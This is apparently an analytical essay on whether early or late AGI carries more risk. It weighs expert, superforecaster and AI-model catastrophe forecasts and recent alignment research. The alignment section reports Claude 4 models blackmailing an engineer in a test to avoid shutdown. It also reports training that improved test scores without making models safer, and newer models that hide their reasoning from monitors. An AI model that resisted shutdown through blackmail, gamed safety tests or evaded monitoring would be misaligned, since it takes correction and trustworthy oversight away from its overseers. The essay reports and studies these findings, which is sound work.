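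The reply is that having few competitors helps only if they use the opportunity to coordinate. Many people blame OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in 2022 for intensifying the race. If they are right, the release both shortened timelines and made coordination harder. Companies that publish their measurements also haven't yet shown that they would stop at a limit.

Supporters also say that today's leading developers take the risk unusually seriously, and that whoever replaces them might not. This is plausible, since several of the leaders founded their companies partly out of concern about AI. But that concern may not survive competition. In 2022, according to documents obtained by *Time*, OpenAI lobbied European officials not to treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. That was a reasonable position for GPT-3, but it shows that a company can worry about AI and still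 resist regulation. Extra years could help even if later leaders care less about the risk, provided that laws come to matter more than the developers' character.

The last argument of this kind is that training now takes such enormous data centers that nobody can do it in secret. Future methods might need so little computing power that governments couldn't tell who was using them. But advanced chips come from a fragile supply chain that depends on a few companies, so governments could slow the spread of computing power. Without such controls, this seems the best of the three arguments, because it depends on hardware getting cheaper rather than on anyone's motives.

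### Calendar time or time with capable models

Altman's argument rests on the belief, which Amodei shares, that a year spent with systems close to AGI is worth much more for safety than a year before they exist. This belief doesn't by itself favor an early date. If safety depended only on the time spent with near-AGI systems, the risk would fall steeply as that period got longer, but AGI in 2032 would be as dangerous as AGI in 2040 if the period were the same length in both cases.

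A simple model shows when an early date carries less risk than a later one. Suppose the risk would be 70% if AGI arrived in 2026, and that each later year spent with near-AGI systems cuts it by 10 percentage points. The table gives the risk if each later year without such systems cuts it by 1 point or by 3.

| AGI arrives | Years with near-AGI systems | Risk, at 1 point per ordinary year | Risk, at 3 points per ordinary year |
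|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 3 | 37% | 31% |
| 2032 | 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 2040 | 3 | 29% | 7% |
| 2040 | 1 | 47% | 21% |

At 1 point per ordinary year, an early AGI with a long last stage (37%) is safer than a late AGI with a short one (47%). The two are equally safe at 2 points, and the late AGI is safer at 3.

But Altman claimed only that an early date makes a slow takeoff more likely, which isn't enough to make the early date safer. Suppose AGI in 2032 has a 70% chance of the long last stage and AGI in 2040 has a 40% chance. If each ordinary year lowers the risk by 1 percentage point, the average risk is about 42% for the early date and 40% for the late one, so the late date is slightly safer. The early date is safer only if it raises the chance of a long last stage by more than 44 percentage points. If each ordinary year lowers the risk by 3 points, no increase in that chance is large enough.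 These numbers are invented, but they show how strong the link between timelines and takeoff speed has to be, even for someone who thinks time with capable models is ten times as valuable as ordinary time.

### Alignment research in 2026

Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traced this mainly to a gap in training. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of conversations, which had been enough for models that only chatted, but Claude 4 could also use tools and act on its own. Researchers could hardly have discovered this gap before such models existed, which supports having more time to study capable models.

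The obvious remedy was to train the model on scenarios like the test. Training on about 10,000 examples in which the model behaved well reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%, averaged over three tests. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set lowered it to about 1%. But training on these scenarios didn't reduce misbehavior in separate audits, and mostly made the test less useful for detecting the problem.

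Kutasov and colleagues had more success with quite different training data, conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. These matched the best result with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better in a broader audit. In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about well-behaved AIs. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

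If fixes remain this easy and continue to work in new situations, the optimists' view that the risk is low whether AGI arrives early or late becomes more believable. The experiments also weaken the case for hurrying. They used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which were no longer Anthropic's newest models. Researchers needed models that could act on their own, but they didn't need the next generation, so they could have learned the same lessons if developers had stopped at that level for a year.

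In December 2026, Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is less encouraging than the May results but doesn't contradict them, since they included a clear example of poor generalization. It suggests that the successes are not yet typical.

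If researchers can correct poor generalization with more work, the risk would fall steeply with extra time, because every new ability creates situations that they have to study, and they will get through fewer of them if progress is fast. If poor generalization is a permanent feature of present methods, extra time won't help much, and Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to the truth in saying that the risk is high whatever the date.

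Some evidence suggests that researchers can improve how alignment training generalizes. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before giving them the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents they were trained on first. Developers therefore have some control over how alignment training generalizes, at least in current models.

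More capable models may also do some of the alignment research. Anthropic had Claude train other models, without human help, to do better on public tests of common alignment failures. If this kind of research proves reliable, a month of alignment work with more capable models will produce more progress than a month does now. But Anthropic acknowledges that measuring success in alignment research is enormously difficult, and *Teaching Claude Why* shows that a model can improve on a test without becoming much safer in other situations.

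The same capabilities can make models harder to study. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model. Pachocki expects the main methods of checking alignment to deteriorate further. Researchers may therefore learn less from a month with the most capable models than from a month with slightly weaker ones that still show their reasoning. If so, Altman's argument would be a reason to spend longer at an intermediate level of capability and reach AGI later.

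## What forecasters say when asked about fast and slow progress

Lifland and Wijk both thought that later AGI would be less dangerous, but two people's answers are weak evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute has put a related question to much larger groups. In mid-2026 it asked its expert panel how likely an AI catastrophe is if AI progresses slowly and if it progresses rapidly. In September it began publishing forecasts by AI models, including forecasts of how the risk would change if AI became more capable than expected.

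### The panel's answers

At its launch in 2025, the panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. It also included 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. The risk survey, which counts only AI catastrophes that kill over a tenth of humanity, ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026.

The table gives the median expert's answers. Those in the last column come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) and are not conditional on how fast AI progresses.

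| Catastrophe by | Slow progress to 2030 | Rapid progress to 2030 | Rapid divided by slow | No assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 | 2% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 | 5% |

The Forecasting Research Institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase by 2030 is more than twelvefold, probably because the scenarios specify the state of AI only up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still an assistant to human workers in 2030, so the 0.08% is the risk from AI that falls well short of AGI. By 2050 or 2100, it may have caught up with AI in the fast scenario.

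*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* also found a fivefold increase, for a narrower danger. The median biology or biosecurity expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Because both figures are annual, the increase can't come from giving the more capable AI more time to do damage.

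### The panelists' reasons

In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because policy and society have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before that could happen.

The panel does expect smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI causes an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. If such an event happens, the median expert gave even odds that it comes by 2035, which makes the chance by then about 31%. The panel also gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union will block the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The panel therefore probably allowed for some government action in its catastrophe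 figures, and someone who expects none should give higher figures.

Panelists also estimated the risk of a catastrophe of the same size from any cause. With rapid progress, the median was 15% by 2100, and AI accounts for about two thirds of that. With slow progress, AI accounts for about 30% of the total. Subtracting AI's share leaves a risk of roughly 5% in both scenarios, so the panelists apparently don't expect rapid progress to make other catastrophes, such as natural pandemics, much less likely. Some doubted that catastrophes involving AI can be separated from others, because they found it hard to imagine a future catastrophe in which AI plays no part.

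The survey also asked about the loss of democracy, which a threshold based on deaths leaves out. The median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that, if progress is rapid, at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. With no assumption about progress, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian countries among the ten to stay about the same.

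### Criticism of the scenarios

The panel's 2025 survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. In the slow one, by the end of 2030, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. It can make a three-minute song as good as a major label's, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. But AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, and people still make almost all scientific breakthroughs. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human programmer and develops new cures for cancer on its own.

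All three describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it. Superhuman AI that governments kept under tight control would still count as rapid progress.

Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that even the slow scenario involves a great deal of progress. Panelists had no option in which AI stalls, and having so much progress in the slowest option might have raised their forecasts. Connacher Murphy, who worked on the survey, replied that panelists choose the scenario that fits best, so "slow" also covers anything slower. Murphy added that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

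Events have since weakened the objection, at least for research. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) recalls that in summer 2026 top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. These are famous open problems in mathematics, and AI solved one in November. The slow scenario now seems to include too little scientific progress, although its household robots may still prove optimistic.

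Bouchard also pointed out that the Institute's 2025 report had presented predicted shares of panelists as probabilities, which led the Institute to correct it. The catastrophe figures don't have this problem, because the 2026 survey asked for probabilities directly.

Bouchard cites a 2023 survey by the Institute in which the median estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage. When they answered with odds of "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. Murphy thinks the gap reflects the difficulty of measuring small probabilities more than the phrasing of the question. Either explanation is a reason to distrust a median as small as 0.08%. If that median had been 0.2%, which is hardly a different opinion, the twelvefold increase by 2030 would have been fivefold.

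### How likely the panel thinks rapid progress is

If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, the overall risk, which assumes neither, would be an average of the risks under each, weighted by how likely each scenario is. The forecast risk by 2050 is 1% with slow progress, 5% with rapid progress and 2% overall. Since 2% is a quarter of the way from 1% to 5%, the implied chance of rapid progress is 25%. The same calculation gives 24% using the risks by 2030 and 38% using those by 2100.

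These numbers should be the same, since the probability that AI progresses rapidly up to 2030 can't depend on which deadline a forecaster has in mind. However, the mismatch doesn't prove that any panelist was inconsistent, because each figure is a median and may come from a different person.

The missing moderate scenario could also explain it. Suppose the chances of slow, moderate and rapid progress are 28%, 49% and 23%. These are the vote shares that the average expert predicted in 2025, used here as if they were probabilities. They give the overall risks in the table if the risk with moderate progress is about 0.1% by 2030, 1.2% by 2050 and 4.4% by 2100. Each of these lies between the slow and rapid figures, so a single set of chances can fit all three deadlines.

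If moderate progress is more dangerous than slow progress, ignoring the moderate scenario overstates the chance of rapid progress. A single person who gave all the answers in the table could therefore put that chance at no more than about 24%.

That now seems low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Misjudging the speed of progress has less effect on the risk estimates within each scenario, because they take that speed as given. Someone who accepts those estimates but thinks rapid and slow progress equally likely would put the overall risk at 0.54% by 2030, 3% by 2050 and 6% by 2100.

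### Forecasts by AI models

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a public dashboard of catastrophe forecasts that are made entirely by AI models. It uses four eligible models, only one from each family, with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. At the launch on September 11, 2026, these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Every week, each model searches the web, chooses what to read and submits its probabilities with a short explanation. The headline figure is the median of the four models' forecasts.

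| Catastrophe by | AIRO | Experts, no assumption | Experts, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 10% |

For 2050 and 2100, the AI models' median is higher than the experts' figure for rapid progress. Different expectations about how fast AI will improve can't explain this, because even an expert certain of rapid progress would give only 5% by 2050. The models' estimates must also reflect a higher risk from AI of a given capability, or a different reading of the question. Their estimates for 2050 range from 1.5% (Opus 5), below the experts' 2%, to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra).

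AIRO also tests how the forecasts depend on AI's capabilities. Each model predicts the highest score that any AI will have on the Epoch index in six months' time. The median prediction for March 10, 2027, was 176. Each model then forecasts the risk again, assuming a score higher or lower than it predicted. When the models assumed a score at their own 75th percentile, which they gave a one-in-four chance of being exceeded, their forecast of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose 1.42-fold. That would raise the headline figure from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

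The experts' estimate of the risk by 2030 is over three times as high when they assume rapid progress as when they assume nothing about its speed. The models' estimate should rise less, because a better score than expected next March is much weaker evidence of rapid progress than AI that matches the best humans by 2030. Both estimates rise with faster progress, but the two results are too different for either to confirm the size of the other's increase.

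### Whether AI models are good at conditional questions

The best AI systems are now about as good as the best people at ordinary forecasting questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* argues this using results from the institute's own benchmark. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots, but the difference was far from statistically significant.

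Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, suspects that some of this skill is copying. Its *Not So Fast* cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prediction-market prices in its instructions. No comparable market exists for a catastrophe by 2050, so any copying would most likely be from published expert opinion.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models a question from a survey of AI researchers about the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no deadline. The models' median answer was 10%. Nine in ten models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk concludes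 that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments. AIRO's four models may therefore amount to much less than four separate opinions. They also search the web, so they could find the expert panel's figures.

Alexander, after talking to people at the Institute, reports that about a year earlier it tested AI models on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The people he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters.

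Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) measured this skill in *ForecastBench-Sim* using Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations compete. They ran eight games to turn 60, then continued each one 1,000 times with different random events to find the true probabilities of later outcomes. For example, if a civilization captured a certain city in 300 of the 1,000 continuations, the true probability was 30%. They gave 24 language models a written report on the game at turn 60 and asked for forecasts. Then they revealed one true fact about what happened later and asked again.

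When the fact should have made a real difference, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they sometimes moved them too much and sometimes too little, so on average the new forecasts were no closer to the truth than the old ones. After learning the fact, the models typically missed the true probability by about 34 percentage points. A rule that ignored the fact and used only how often such events happened in other games missed by about 25. For AIRO, this suggests trusting the direction of the 1.42-fold increase more than its size.

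The models did better when the condition was a deliberate change. Lee and colleagues asked them to predict how many people would catch a disease in simulated epidemics if part of the population were vaccinated. All 23 models in the comparison beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine, and the more capable models tended to be more accurate.

The models that Lee and colleagues tested did badly with rare events, which matters for catastrophe forecasts. In a city-building game, the average true probability of the rare events was 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. More capable models overestimated less. If AIRO's models share this fault, the risks they forecast are too high at every deadline. The fault may be smaller in AIRO's models because they can do their own research, whereas Lee and colleagues gave models only a summary of each game and mostly ran them at their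 lowest reasoning settings.

It is less clear how models err when something is growing fast, as AI's capabilities are. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that more capable models made worse long-range forecasts of epidemics, house prices and inflation when rapid growth came to an end. These models extended the trend too confidently and set the top of their range too high. One model's answer on Brazilian inflation included the possibility that a currency reform might stop it, but its forecast still followed the trend and was millions of times too high. However, Lee and colleagues found that models on average set the upper part of their range too low, both in Freeciv and in historical measles outbreaks. So there is no simple correction for AI forecasts of AI progress.

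AI forecasts can also contradict each other. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) asked models for the probabilities of related stock market events and calculated how much a gambler could be sure of winning by betting against them. No set of bets is sure to win against consistent probabilities, but the models' answers often allowed one. The inconsistency grew when the events had more logical connections, and irrelevant details could make it ten times worse. AIRO's questions are closely connected, since a catastrophe by 2030 is also one by 2050, and the overall risk must equal the average of the risks at every possible level of capability.

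### Likelier AGI or more dangerous AGI

Both studies compare worlds with more and less capable AI by a certain date, rather than worlds where AGI arrives early and late. Rapid progress could raise the risk by 2100 because AGI is more likely to exist by then, or because early AGI is more dangerous, and the answers don't show how much each reason contributes.

The panel put the risk by 2100 at 2% after slow progress and 10% after rapid progress. Very different beliefs could have led to the 2% figure. For simplicity, the table assumes that all of the risk comes from AGI.

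| Chance of AGI by 2100 after slow progress | Risk by 2100 if it arrives | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 2% |
| 40% | 5% | 2% |
| 80% | 2.5% | 2% |

In the first row, late AGI is as dangerous as early AGI, and slow progress is safer only because AGI probably doesn't arrive this century. In the last row, AGI probably does arrive, and slow progress is safer mostly because late AGI is a quarter as dangerous as early AGI.

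The panel's forecast of an 80% chance of AGI by 2100 points towards the last row. If rapid progress has a 25% chance and always leads to AGI, the chance of AGI in the remaining futures must be about 73% for the overall chance to be 80%. The risk from late AGI would then be only about 2.7%.

Late AGI has less time to cause a catastrophe before 2100, which explains some of that difference but probably not all of it. In the rapid scenario, the risk reaches 5% by 2050, about 20 years after the powerful systems appear. If late AGI were equally dangerous, even AGI arriving in 2080 would carry a 5% risk by 2100, and the panel expects AGI well before 2080.

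This hints that the experts think early AGI is more dangerous, but it combines medians from two surveys that asked about different things. The rapid scenario includes AI that matches the best humans at physical tasks, while the panel's definition of AGI covers only non-physical work. Some of the extra danger may therefore come from the AI being more capable rather than from it arriving early. The Institute could test this by asking its panel Lifland's question with the same definition of AGI for every period.

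## Whether risk estimates rose as timelines shortened

If people think early AGI is more dangerous, their risk estimates should have risen over the past decade, because they now expect AGI much sooner. Estimates with a deadline should have risen anyway, because people now think AGI is more likely to arrive before the deadline. Estimates that assume AGI and have no deadline are therefore a better test.

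### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, surveys researchers who publish at leading machine learning conferences. It asks them when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It then asks them to assume such machines exist and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst of which is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

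| Survey | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 2060 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 5% |

The median risk estimate was 5% in every survey, even as the expected date moved closer. That date hardly changed in the first six years, then came 13 years closer in 14 months, a period that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. AI Impacts reported that the expected date for the full automation of labor, which the survey asks about separately, came forward by almost five decades.

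AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reused almost all of the 2016 questions and drew on the same two conferences. The *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* added four more venues and had about four times as many participants, so the change in who answered may have created or hidden shifts in opinion. Its mean estimate for the worst outcome was 9%, which is higher than the median because a minority of researchers were much more worried than the rest.

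The median could have stayed at 5% even if researchers' risk estimates rose slightly, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers. Moving AGI almost two decades closer raised the overall risk by about a tenth on Lifland's 2022 figures and by almost half on Wijk's. A researcher who started at 5% and raised that estimate in the same proportion would reach about 5.5% or 7.3%, and might still answer 5%. The surveys are evidence against a much steeper link, however. If AI researchers had believed that each year sooner AGI arrives adds a percentage point of risk, as McAleese assumed, the median would have risen from 5% to 18%.

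An older survey shows no rise either. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016, first published in a short version in 2014) reported a median date for AGI of 2040 to 2050 and about a one-in-three chance that the outcome would be bad or extremely bad. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the mean answers for "on balance bad" and "extremely bad" add up to 27%. The two groups, surveyed roughly a decade apart, expected AGI at about the same time and gave similar risks. The surveys chose their experts differently, so the small drop means little.

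More recently, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. That suggests widespread worry about the pace, but it doesn't show that risk estimates rose, because someone who has always put the risk at 5% could also want AI to slow down.

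### People who gave more than one estimate

Each survey reaches different researchers, so it would be better to follow the same people over time. Wikipedia's article *P(doom)* lists the estimates of well-known people, but looking for changes by comparing versions of the list can be very misleading.

Yoshua Bengio's P(doom) is 50% in a June 2025 copy of the list and 20% in a late 2026 version. Both cite the same 2023 interview, in which he gave a 50% chance that AI would reach human level within a decade, so someone had entered his P(AGI) as his P(doom). Geoffrey Hinton gave estimates of over 50% and 10–20% in the same 2024 conversation, so the apparent drop is not a change over time. The higher number is his own impression, which he lowers to allow for what other people think. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave his estimate of 5–50% in 2011. The newer list dates it to May 2025,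 which is when an editor looked up the source.

After setting aside errors like these, a few people have two estimates from different years:

| Person | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety | About 20% (2021) | Over 80% (2023) |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | 60% (2023) | 70% (2025) |
| Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum | 10% (2023) | 12% (2025) |
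| Dario Amodei | 10–25% (2023) | 25% (2025) |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% (2024) | 10–20% (2026) |

None of the five estimates fell, and only Hendrycks's rose by much. They were given without dates for AGI, and most have no stated deadline, so it's hard to tell whether shorter timelines caused even the small increases. Some of the best-known pessimists can't be used to test this because their estimates have almost no room to rise. Yudkowsky's, for example, is over 95%.

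Lifland has published both a timeline and a risk estimate. According to Longterm Wiki, an AI-generated reference site, his median date for AGI moved from about 2050 in July 2022 to 2038 in January 2024 and 2031 in April 2025, then back to 2035 in January 2026. In 2022 he put the risk given AGI at about 50%. The June 2025 list, which describes him as a co-author of AI 2027, has him at 35–40%. His P(doom) therefore appears to have fallen while his timeline shortened by almost two decades.

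But the 35–40% comes from an interview in February 2023, only five months after the forecast of 50%. The list doesn't include the outcome, deadline or condition Lifland had in mind. The two estimates might even be consistent. If the later one allows for the chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, a 50% risk given AGI and a 75% chance of AGI by 2100 would make it 37.5%. The AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, now puts the risk at 75% if takeoff goes at full speed, with nobody slowing AI down. Because of that condition, the 75% doesn't show that his overall estimate has risen.

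Paul Christiano's worry has become more urgent. In 2023 he gave about a 20% chance of an AI takeover. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as now seeing "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He could say this even if his estimate of the total risk were still 20%, as long as he now placed most of that risk in the next few years.

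### A rise of fourteen points

The blogger Liam Robins publishes every step of his calculation, so it's possible to work out how much a shorter timeline contributed. In Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, the estimate is five times as high as the 3.38% he had published a year earlier. (A copy of the earlier post, Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, has a different number again, which is a reminder not to take the decimal places seriously.)

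Robins lists claims that would each undermine the case for doom, such as "AGI isn't coming soon" and "intelligence yields moral goodness", then gives each a probability and combines them into what he calls his inside view. Over the year he lowered the probability that AGI isn't coming soon from 15% to 5%. He also became less confident that intelligence makes AI moral, and more confident that people could catch and stop a dangerous system. On net, these changes raised his inside view from 37.5% to 42.2%.

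In 2025 he had divided his inside-view estimate by more than ten, partly because past predictions of the end of the world were all wrong and partly because AI developers and governments seemed calm. He now considers that a mistake, arguing that most people who predicted doom in the past had no expertise in what they warned about and that AI developers are no longer calm. Instead he takes a weighted average, with 40% on his inside-view estimate and 60% on the median superforecaster's 0.88% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. The table applies his changes one at a time.

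| Change | Resulting P(doom) |
|---|---|
| Original 2025 estimate | 3.4% |
| New way of allowing for other people's opinions | 15.5% |
| AGI more likely to come soon | 17.3% |
| Other changes of view | 17.4% |

The shorter timeline accounts for less than two of the fourteen points. It raises his estimate only by making AGI more likely to arrive, because he doesn't treat early AGI as more dangerous. His new method also depends heavily on the weight given to superforecasters, which he calls largely arbitrary. If he gave them 80% of the weight, as he says he did the year before, his P(doom) would be about 9%.

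### Superforecasters in 2022 and 2026

The speed of AI progress has surprised superforecasters, so their estimates are a useful test of whether risk estimates rise as timelines shorten. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated various dangers to humanity and tried to change each other's minds. The median superforecaster gave a 2.1% chance that AI would kill over a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and a 0.38% chance that it would cause human extinction by then. The median AI expert gave 12% and 3%. Excluding a few participants who answered zero, the middle 90% of extinction estimates ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

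The same superforecasters had given AI only a 2.3% chance of the gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad that it achieved in July 2025. Robins reports that when the Institute surveyed its panel in mid-2026, the median superforecaster put the risk of the same kind of AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.4%, which was higher than in earlier surveys of the panel. Despite the surprise at the Olympiad, this was only about a third of a percentage point higher than the 2022 tournament's estimate. The panel and the tournament had different members, and that alone could explain such a small difference.

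The Institute had already found a likely reason for this. In 2023 it brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 skeptics, and asked them to find questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds the most. Progress in many AI capabilities mattered little to either side. The skeptics said they would respond to demonstrations of dangerous behavior, such as AI seeking power. Someone who reasons this way may have little reason to raise their P(doom) when AI wins a gold medal in mathematics years earlier than expected.

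### Why the worried and the skeptical disagree

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on the 2023 project, also shows how much of the gap between people's risk estimates comes from their timelines. Nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism community recommended the experts who made up the concerned group. The two groups spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The skeptics worked a median of 80 hours and the concerned group a median of 31. The third row of the table is calculated from the first two.

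| Median answer | Concerned | Skeptical |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Implied risk given powerful AI | 23% | 0.13% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

"Powerful AI" here means AI that outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains, which is close to AGI. The skeptics thought it slightly more likely to arrive this century than the concerned group did, so P(AGI by 2100) explains none of the gap in P(doom). The groups might still have disagreed about when in the century it would arrive.

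The two groups disagreed about what would happen next. The concerned group expected AI to become the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the skeptics expected that to take another four centuries. Some skeptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people. So timelines matter to the disagreement if they include the time from AGI to AI that far surpasses humans. Showing a skeptic that AGI is coming in 2030 would not address their doubts about what happens afterward.

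The groups also disagreed about how often AI would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. Skeptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often driven less intelligent ones to extinction.

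Eight weeks of discussion barely narrowed the gap between the concerned group and the skeptics. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, though many participants said that something other than the arguments had changed their minds. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum took the failure to persuade smart people with excellent forecasting records as a strong sign that the case for a high risk isn't good enough. This is less convincing because those records include few forecasts about unprecedented technology.

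Other evidence suggests that beliefs about what AI is like matter more than beliefs about when it will arrive. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts in 2025 and found that they fell into two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. The least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. Only 21% of those surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that an AI with almost any goal would find it useful to gain power and avoid being shut down.

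*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down what guests said on the Lex Fridman podcast into individual premises. The guests' disagreements about existential risk came mostly from forecasts and beliefs about what causes what, and rarely from current facts. Yann LeCun, a prominent skeptic, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks doom is almost certain, agree on what AI can do today and that human extinction would be unacceptable, but disagree about how fast AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from its failures. LeCun argues that new technologies have always led to countermeasures, so a shorter timeline would worry him only if it left too little time to develop them. The analysis covers only the reasons people give in public, which may not be their actual reasons.

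Heninger had no data to support his suspicion of a general feeling of doom, but a little data is now available. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields gave their median date for AGI and their probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. The typical answers were 2033 and 25%. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in dates account for about 6% of the variation in risk.

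That is far from the heavy correlation Kokotajlo thought there should be. But this group was poorly suited to testing for one, because its timelines varied little. Everyone's median date fell between 2027 and 2045, and people who expect AGI much later than that rarely become leaders in AI safety.

### How far recent forecasts were off

Timelines have shortened further since those surveys. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years and is "updating nearer and nearer", The Free Press Journal reported in *"It's Soon"* (October 2026). In November, Legg put the chance of what he calls Minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*.

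In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. They consider this milestone reached roughly when a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their main reason is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November.

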